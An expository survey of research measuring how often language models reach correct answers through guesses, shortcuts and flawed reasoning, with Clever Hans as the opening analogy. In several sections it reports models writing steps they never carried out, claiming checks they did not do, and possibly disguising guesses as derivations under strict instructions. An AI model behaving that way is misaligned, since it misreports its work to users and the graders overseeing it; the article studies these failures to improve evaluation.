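# Estimating how often correct model outputs come from spurious routes rather than sound reasoning

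## What it means to be right by a spurious route

People usually judge a language model by how many of its answers are correct. A correct answer may come from working the problem out, but it may also come from a guess, a remembered answer, a hint in the wording of the question, or two mistakes that cancel. The answers alone rarely show which of these happened, and a model that was right by luck or by a hint may go wrong once the questions change. Psychologists faced the same problem more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

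### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse whose owner, the Berlin mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, name musical notes and give the weekday of a date. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Stumpf's assistant, Pfungst, then ran the control that earlier observers had neglected, comparing questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew (*Clever Hans*, 1907).

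When shown numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. Large blinders had much the same effect. Hans was correct in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

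Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked up, barely visibly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until Hans had tapped 14 times, and only then did Hans stop.

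Even under careful controls, some correct answers come from default guesses or leaks, as in the few cases where Hans was right without his questioner's help. He often tapped 3, which accounted for a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst. In 20 blind trials on musical pitch, his only success was the note e, whose correct response was three taps. He also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right, but his keeper was standing by and knew those dates.

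### Scoring and training by the answer alone

Von Osten's audiences used what researchers now call outcome-only evaluation, which scores the final answer or test result and ignores how it was reached. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, work this way. A program compares the model's final number with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

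Language models can give us more to inspect than a final answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solved many more word problems when the prompt included a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Without worked steps in the prompt, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

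Newer "reasoning models" write long chains of thought without such examples. Developers often train them with an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Hans's bread, carrots and sugar were outcome rewards too. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, a fixed rule checked each final answer, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The model was also rewarded for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

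Hans's trick is an example of what machine learning researchers call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder testing conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Location, shape and the number of white pixels all fit the training pictures equally well, so no test drawn from the same source could have distinguished these rules.

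Geirhos and colleagues also describe a similar real case, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts Hans's cue as a shortcut of this kind, though it describes the cue as facial expression. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still stop him with a movement of the head.

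### The spurious share

Call a route to an answer sound if it gives good grounds for the answer and would also work on relevantly similar questions. Call a route to a correct answer spurious if it lacks such grounds. Let C mean that the model's answer to a question is correct, and S that the model reached it by a sound route. The spurious share is the fraction of correct answers that came by a spurious route:

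P(not S | C) = P(C and not S) / P(C) = 1 − P(C and S) / P(C)

The term P(C and S) is useful on its own because it is the accuracy a model would have if examiners credited only sound answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, 60 of them by sound reasoning. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, its accuracy counting only sound answers is 60%, and its spurious share is 20/80, or 25%. Spurious answers are 20% of all its answers but 25% of its correct ones, so it matters which denominator a study uses. A model with a lower spurious share is not necessarily better. One that gets 40 of the same questions right, 36 of them by sound reasoning, has a spurious share of only 10% but solves 24 fewer questions soundly than the first model.

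In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a correct answer to a hard science question a "solution hack" when a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the question was meant to test. They estimate that the share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. In a much older study, Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions to school-level word problems by LaMDA, a Google model, and found two in which the chain of thought had reached the right answer by coincidence. That is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%.

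The gap between these figures partly reflects harder questions. It also reflects different ideas of what "not S" means.

### Unintended, unsound, fragile

Studies often merge three properties of a route that can come apart.

A route is *unintended* if it is not the method that the question tests. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such routes in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as tables of digits, one digit per colour. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, proposed finding the digits that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and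 produced the correct grid, although the digits were arbitrary labels for the colours.

About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's model o3 came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect. For people the figure was about 7%, but the comparison is loose because the people saw pictures instead of digits, and nobody could classify roughly 19% of the rules behind their correct grids. Beger and colleagues note that an unintended rule is not necessarily incorrect. They are concerned with the distinction cognitive scientists draw between performance, the observed score, and competence, the general ability the test should measure. Performance can also understate competence. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%.

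In their three repeated runs on 48 puzzles, the overall proportions held steady, but the class of rule given for a puzzle stayed the same all three times in only about 55% of cases. The spurious share therefore describes how a model behaves over many attempts under a given prompt, and doesn't imply that the model uses a fixed strategy for each question.

A route is *unsound* if the written argument has a false or missing step. A solver can use the expected method, make two errors and still reach the right number. An unexpected method can also be flawless. Ren and colleagues give the example of a solver who uses bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the answer, on a question that called for analysis. They also gave about 220 correct solutions to a checker that looks only for wrong steps. It passed 14.7% of the hacks and found fault with 53.0% of the solutions they regarded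 as clean, so finding wrong steps is evidently a different task from finding bypassed methods. A grader of soundness also needs its own measurements of sensitivity, the fraction of unsound solutions it flags, and specificity, the fraction of sound solutions it passes.

A route is *fragile* if it would fail on similar questions, as the location rule did for stars and moons. Fragile routes cause errors under distribution shift, when people use a model in conditions that differ from those in which it was tested. An investigator can test for fragility without reading any reasoning, but has to decide which questions count as similar.

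The written text may also not be what produced the answer. Wei and colleagues said in 2022 only that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have arrived at its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the model reasons as a human would. Hans's spectators faced a similar problem. When the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, Hans had already begun to lower his hoof for another tap and pulled it back in mid-air, which looked to onlookers as if he had caught his own mistake.

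### Six primes and a cancelled six

The distinctions affect how an examiner should count an answer. One problem in the study by Ren and colleagues gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must lie near it. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched.

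Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. They judge that a shortcut replaced the step the question was built to test, that it bypassed the targeted skill, and that the reasoning failed to establish the answer independently. The first two judgments are reasonable if the question was meant to elicit number theory. The third is hard to accept, because every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation. Six primes that multiply to N are therefore its only prime factors, and no other answer is possible.

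The method also works for any question of this form, provided that the numbers are small enough to test. The sixth root of a product of six different numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest of them, so a search outward from that point will find the primes. Although the route is unintended, it doesn't rely on luck, so its answers should count as sound when computing the spurious share. This assumes that the model really did the checking, which may not hold. In another solution from the same study, a model reported an exhaustive primality check on a number that is composite (23² × 1867).

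Such cases probably don't inflate the published figures by much, though the extent is unclear. Numerical search and enumeration together make up about 16% of the hacks in mathematics and under 6% in physics and chemistry, and not all of those searches end in a conclusive check. Guessed formulas and answers are far more common. For example, one model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it had the stated 81% of metal by mass, and stopped. The answer was correct but not justified, because the model never computed the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have excluded both.

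An old schoolroom joke shows all three faults. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) calls getting "the right answer by the wrong method". Nobody teaches the method, no rule of arithmetic justifies it, and it almost never works. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* gives the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which it does: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Excluding those containing zeros, 360 such fractions have a numerator whose last digit matches the denominator's first, so the method succeeds about once in 90 tries. Applied to 13/34, it also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Outcome-only evaluation gives full marks to both the cancelled 6s and the six primes.

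The available kinds of evidence bear on different properties:

| Kind of evidence | What investigators do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Graded solutions | Read the written argument and mark its steps or its method | Unsound or unintended routes, as far as the text reveals them |
| Altered questions (counterfactual perturbation) | Change the question in a controlled way and see whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should | Fragile routes |
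| Attribution | Assign credit for an output to parts of the input or to training examples | Unintended routes, such as reliance on a cue or a recalled answer |
| Causal intervention | Alter the written reasoning or the network's internal states and measure the effect on the answer | Whether the text or a given internal state produced the answer |
| Training experiments | Reward only the final answer and follow what happens to the reasoning | Whether unsound routes become more or less common |
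| Audits of code and agents | Inspect programs that pass their tests, and the actions behind tasks that software agents complete | Unintended or fragile success |

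## Grading the written solutions behind correct answers

The most direct way to estimate the spurious share is to read the solutions behind a set of correct answers and count the unsound ones. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their estimates range from a few percent of correct answers to almost 70%, largely because they told their graders to look for different things.

### Shortcuts on hard science questions

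Ren and colleagues made the most detailed count for recent models in their study of solution hacks. They gave eleven models problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and collected 3,528 solutions. Some problems came from contests, and the rest from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard specialist questions. The prompt asked for full step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts.

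Three questions decide whether a solution is a hack:

1. Did a shortcut replace a step that the problem exists to test? Guessing an incidental value along the way is not enough.
2. Did the shortcut bypass the skill in question, or was it a legitimate alternative way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique, such as trying a candidate answer, can therefore be a hack in one solution and clean in another. The thallium solution described earlier was a hack because the model named a compound first and then checked it against a single number. In a clean solution to another problem about a metal salt, the model first reduced the data to an equation with one unknown. It then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

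Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution, without seeing an automatic auditor's verdicts. They labelled 35.2% of the solutions as hacks. This figure does not estimate how common hacks are, because Ren and colleagues deliberately oversampled solutions that the auditor had flagged. The researchers used the labels to tune and test a panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2), which then graded the full set by majority vote. No model voted on its own solutions, and the panel was not given the reference answers. On the labelled sample, the panel missed 39% of the solutions that specialists had labelled as hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of those they had labelled as clean, so its verdicts are approximate.

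The panel's results were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
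| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The hacked share of correct answers ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%, as quoted earlier. Giving hacked answers no credit also changes the rankings. GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary accuracy but falls to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

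The top of the range, GPT-4.1's 44.1%, deserves less weight than the rest. GPT-4.1 is an old model that the study included as a weak reference point, and it got only about one problem in ten right. If the solutions were spread evenly over the models, that is some 30 to 35 correct answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 61%. Ren and colleagues write that the hacked share grows steeply as models weaken, but this trend depends on the two weakest models. Among the other nine, the share is between 8% and 24% and is only weakly correlated with accuracy (about −0.2).

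Weak models hack more often overall, but few of their hacks reach the right answer. GPT-4.1 hacked in 60.4% of its solutions, and only 7% of those solutions were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked far less often, but its hacked solutions were correct about as often as its clean ones.

### The kinds of shortcut

Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five kinds, plus a catch-all category. In *numerical search*, the model narrows down a value by repeated calculation when the problem calls for a derivation. In *enumeration*, it tries candidates, often stopping at the first one that fits. *Pattern guessing* extends a pattern from a few cases without proof. *Formula guessing* starts from a formula the model remembers or finds plausible, then fits or checks it. *Answer guessing* does the same with a complete answer, without ruling out alternatives. The catch-all category includes solutions that drop a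 stated condition and solve an easier problem.

Formula guessing makes up 44% of the hacks in mathematics and 66% in physics, while answer guessing makes up 60% in chemistry. These proportions are rough because, when a specialist and the initial auditor both flagged a solution, they agreed on the kind of hack less than half the time.

In one physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck on the tension, then recalled that such a rope hangs in a parabola and added two lines of justification. The fact is true, but recalling it would not help with a rope whose natural length is greater than zero. In a mathematics problem, a model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It wrote down a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it without arguing that a longer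 tour is impossible. Another model guessed more openly, writing "I will bet on a small solution I missed."

### Difficulty and the choice of denominator

In the study, hacking rises from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on HLE. These are shares of *all* solutions, right and wrong, so they don't measure how often correct answers come from spurious routes. A model that guesses raises these figures equally whether the guess is right or wrong.

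The difference hardly matters for the easy, textbook-level problems. Of the 603 solutions in that separate set, 89.1% were correct, and hacks would be only 2.5% of the correct ones even if every hack had produced a right answer. This conversion doesn't work for the harder problems, because hacks and clean solutions succeed at different rates. Part of the rise also comes from pooling strong models with weak ones. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the figures are 16.1% on contest problems and 26.3% on HLE.

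Difficulty does not fully explain the differences either. On PHYBench, a physics set among the hardest in the study, the panel flagged 16% of solutions, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than symbolic formulas.

### Forbidding the shortcuts

Ren and colleagues tested whether models that hack a problem could have solved it properly. They told the three panel models not to take shortcuts, using four differently worded instructions on contest and HLE problems. The mildest instruction explained how graders would award credit and still allowed enumeration where it was the proper method. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, use only that method, and label each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model abstain by declaring that it could not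 solve the problem rigorously.

Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstention rose from zero to 22.5%. Sound accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly without a hack, fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The share of correct answers that were hacks fell from about 16% to 6%.

Ren and colleagues argue that the models could not derive the answers they hacked, because forbidding shortcuts mostly turned the lost score into abstentions, not sound solutions. This is good evidence for the hardest problems, where sound accuracy stayed flat. It is weaker for contest mathematics, where one instruction raised sound accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. There, the model seems to have hacked at least some answers that it could have derived properly.

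The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 3.4 were correct answers with sound reasoning. Most of that 3.4-point loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose sound accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.1. The mildest instruction did not lower sound accuracy, which was 35.1% out of an overall accuracy of 39.8%, but about 12% of the correct answers were still hacks.

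On the problems that the models still attempted under the strictest instruction, accuracy was 43.0%, hardly better than before, but sound accuracy rose from 34.7% to 40.4%. So the models were poor at abstaining when they would have been wrong, but better when they could not have justified the answer.

Part of the fall in hacks could be due to concealment. A model required to show a derivation may present a guess as one, and the automatic graders were prone to miss such guesses. The option to abstain should make this less common, but nobody has measured how much concealment remained.

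### Flawed steps in competition mathematics

A hack can consist entirely of true statements. Other researchers look for false or missing steps instead, whatever the method.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a particularly strict version of this test on solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with outcome rewards. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Graduate students with experience of mathematics competitions graded the solutions with the official ones at hand, and different annotators reviewed each label over three rounds.

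The models got 117 of the 146 answers right, and 58 of those 117 (49.6%) had sound reasoning. The flawed share was therefore 50.4%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%. It varied by source:

- 24 of 52 correct answers were flawed on problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad.
- 22 of 52 were flawed on problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset that draws on an online mathematics forum.
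- All 13 were flawed on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. In their table, however, 57.7% is the share of that dataset's correct answers with sound solutions, so the flawed share is 42.3%.

The IMO result rests on only 13 answers, and a true soundness rate as high as about 25% could still produce no sound solutions among them. Such a result is also to be expected on these problems, because they ask for a proof even when a solver can guess the short final answer from small cases.

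Minor slips don't seem to explain the high overall figure. Across all the flawed solutions in the dataset, the annotators attributed 59.8% to logical fallacies and 34.1% to guessing, which leaves about 6% for calculation errors and everything else. That breakdown includes proofs and wrong answers, though, so the mix of flaws behind correct answers might differ.

### More attempts, more lucky ones

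Developers often let a model try a problem many times. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N solutions and a second model picks the one it rates highest. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether this filters out bad reasoning by having people read the solutions that reached correct answers. The annotators marked a solution as a false positive if it had a jump in the reasoning or an error of logic, calculation or concept. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

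The solutions came from general-purpose Llama 3 models and from Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics. Accuracy rose as N increased to as many as 256, whether or not false positives counted as correct, but the gap between the two measures persisted. The false-positive share of correct answers was higher on harder benchmarks and for the general-purpose models. On AIME problems, it was higher for Llama with 70 billion parameters than for a specialised Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Wang and colleagues show these rates only in graphs, so the pattern is more useful than any single number.

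In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model responded to an AIME problem about pairs of subsets with seven headed steps, each describing a calculation it never carried out, and then gave the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. More likely, the model reproduced the published answer from its training data or did some computation that it did not write down.

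False positives are even more common under a metric called pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is right. The reason is simple. If each guess has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of N guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that guesses at random among a thousand possible answers has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 independent attempts. If it can narrow the possibilities to a hundred, the chance is about 92%. A high pass@N score is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning when the answers are easy to guess.

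Even with written criteria, graders have to make difficult judgments. In one problem, the model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It wrote that the sum was about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, but its answer of 3 was still right. Wang and colleagues count this as a false positive, despite their allowance for minor errors. The method is correct and would usually work on similar questions, but the same slip could give a wrong answer if the sum were close to a whole number.

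### A percentage that depends on a threshold

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest figures. It covers 10,734 solutions by three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to school-level word problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three larger models marked each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). A solution's score is the average of its marks, and a solution scoring below 0.8 counts as flawed. On average, 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's came from flawed solutions.

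Because of the threshold, the same error can fail a short solution but not a longer one. If a solution has k steps and loses L marks in total, its score is 1 − L/k. A solution with one wrong step in four scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while one with one wrong step in five scores exactly 0.8, the threshold, and passes even if the answer depends on the wrong step. A single partly flawed step fails a two-step solution but not a three-step one.

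Small changes in the threshold would change whether many solutions pass. At 0.9, one partly flawed step would fail any solution of up to four steps, and one wrong step would fail any solution of up to nine. At 0.7, one wrong step would fail only solutions of up to three steps. Solutions to school-level problems are often about this length. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but reports the share of flawed answers only at 0.8. The 50–69% range could therefore be much lower or higher at an equally reasonable threshold.

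The scoring method seems to matter a lot. On word problems, between 44% and 63% of the small models' correct answers fell below the threshold. In an older count, Wei and colleagues read 50 correct LaMDA solutions and found only two that had reached the answer by coincidence. The models differ, but the newer ones are unlikely to rely on luck ten times as often. A solution can get a mediocre average mark without its answer being lucky. Advani reports that the three judges agreed with one another fairly well, but does not report how well they agreed with people.

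Models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In the paper's opening example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The product is actually 16, so the second error cancels the first. Such a solution would fail at any sensible threshold.

### Comparing the stated rule with the intended one

In their study of the ConceptARC grid puzzles, Beger and colleagues asked each model for the rule it had found as well as the finished grid, and compared that rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind. One researcher classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but relies on something else) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples). A second researcher reviewed each decision. In a separate check, four annotators classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on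 average.

The 27% figure for o3 given earlier comes from 480 puzzles that the models received as digits, with Python tools available. It consists of 20.9% unintended rules and 6.3% incorrect ones. The total was about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because many of the human rules could not be classified. Excluding them, it is 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could still be much smaller than 20 points. The original experimenters also collected no rules for people's wrong grids.

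The published percentages also allow a rough check on whether unintended rules are fragile. When o3 stated the intended rule, it drew the correct grid about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost identical, and those for Claude Sonnet 4 are 77% and 36%. Many unintended rules therefore fitted all the examples but failed on the next grid. Some of the difference may arise because puzzles that lead to unintended rules are harder.

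In one puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of the rectangle around it. This happened to identify the bottom shape in every example. In another puzzle, only two outputs were plausible, a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a solver who didn't know the rule would guess correctly half the time.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Besides o3, whose figures were given earlier, this was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated the intended rule for 23.5% of puzzles but got only 5.8% of the grids right, and of Claude Sonnet 4, at 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misread the images. Even so, 30% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Scoring by accuracy therefore credited some unintended or incorrect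 rules but missed a larger number of intended ones, and the spurious share measures only the first of these errors.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the lowest rates come from multiple-choice questions. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six Llama and Qwen models factual questions in six languages, mostly on history, geography and politics. They removed the final answer from each response and had another model infer which option the remaining text supported. Among correct answers, the share that the text failed to support was usually below 5%. The main exception was world history in Korean, where it was 44% to 51% for all six models. A jump this uniform suggests a fault in the data or the grading. The test is also lenient, because a text full of false claims passes if it leads to the right option.

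The main estimates are:

| Study | Models and questions | Graders | What counts against a correct answer | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA; school-level word problems | Researchers | Reasoning reached the answer by coincidence | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Six Llama and Qwen models; multiple-choice factual questions | One model | Text does not support the chosen option | Mostly under 5% |
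| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models; contest and HLE science problems | Panel of three models, tuned on specialists' labels | Shortcut replaced the step being tested | 8.2–44.1% |
| Beger and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4; grid puzzles as text | Researchers | Stated rule was unintended or incorrect | 19–28% (people: about 7%) |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B; competition mathematics | Graduate students | Any step that did not follow | 50.4% |
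| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Math; competition mathematics | Human annotators | Jump or error, apart from minor ones | Graphs only; higher on harder problems |
| Advani | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters; word problems, science and multi-fact questions | Three models | Average step mark below 0.8 | 50–69% |

Differences in strictness probably explain more of the spread than any other factor. The clearest evidence comes from studies that apply two standards to the same solutions. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined one model's solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects each, but only 0.17 fatal ones, so at most 17% of them contained a fatal defect, while the share with any defect could be several times higher. The gap is wider on physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 24 solutions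 that reached the correct answer but contained an error, and only two of those lacked a valid argument for the answer.

A sensible standard can be lenient about some errors and strict about others. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs by language models, passed solutions with a small, easily fixed computational mistake. They failed solutions that called a non-obvious step trivial or extended a pattern without proving it. By these rules, the solution with the slip over ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 would probably pass, and the one with the formula for the tour through 1,038 points would fail. Counting failures under these rules is closer to what the spurious share should measure than counting every flaw.

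Difficulty, answer format and model strength are easier to understand together. Suppose a model solves a fraction s of the problems soundly, guesses at all the others, and guesses right with probability g. Its spurious share is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If g is 5%, the spurious share is about 0.6% on easy problems, where s is 90%, and about 17% on hard ones, where s is 20%, even though the model is no better at guessing. If the answers are easier to guess and g is 20%, the share on the hard problems rises to 44%.

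A stronger model has a higher s, which lowers the hacked share, but it may also have a higher g, because it can recall more formulas and is better at recognizing plausible answers. These two effects can offset each other, which may be why accuracy predicts the hacked share so poorly among the nine better models that Ren and colleagues tested.

All these figures come from models that are no longer the best available. LaMDA, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models are well behind the current leaders, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models than any of theirs in the eleven-model comparison.

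Newer models often take fewer shortcuts than the ones they replace, but not always. Ren and colleagues found that hacks as a share of all solutions, not just correct ones, fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate.

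## How grading errors distort the estimate

Graders sometimes pass unsound solutions, which makes the spurious share look too small, and sometimes flag sound ones, which makes it look too large. The first mistake is easier to make when the answer is correct. A grader who can solve the problem knows from a wrong answer that the solution contains an error and looks for it, but will find a flaw behind a correct answer only by checking the steps.

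*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who is asked for (−8) − (−5) and writes that 8 minus 5 is 3, so the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela also had Gemini 3 Flash look for errors in 400 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had already found a mistake in every solution. Gemini detected an error in 93.5% of the solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of those with correct answers.

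### Flawed reasoning with a correct answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a larger test of this weakness. They took sound solutions to school and competition problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer, which gave them 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds:

- The question no longer contains a fact that the solution uses.
- The steps are in a random order.
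- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular, asserting the answer in impressive language.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, with 3 only for flawless work. Any mark below 3 counted as correct grading for a flawed solution. The instructions included six marked examples, one of which lost two marks because its steps were out of order. Sun and colleagues gave the same instructions to nine reasoning models and 195 people. They also tested both groups on solving the problems and on two control sets, where every solution with a correct answer also had correct reasoning.

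| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a correct answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a correct answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 did worst on the last task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. Even Fable 5 was at least 11 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, while people were only 6 points worse. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the people worked only on school-level problems. The people were also close to chance when a step was missing.

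These scores probably exaggerate how often graders miss a lucky answer, because some of the flaws are mild. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution correctly gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and labeled it minor. Many teachers would agree, and the method would work for any similar trip.

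The circular arguments are closer to what a study of spurious routes needs to detect, and the models detected most of them. One exception was a solution to a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the solution contains no such equation. But it does say in words that 20 and its double make 60, so the model's reading was generous but had some basis.

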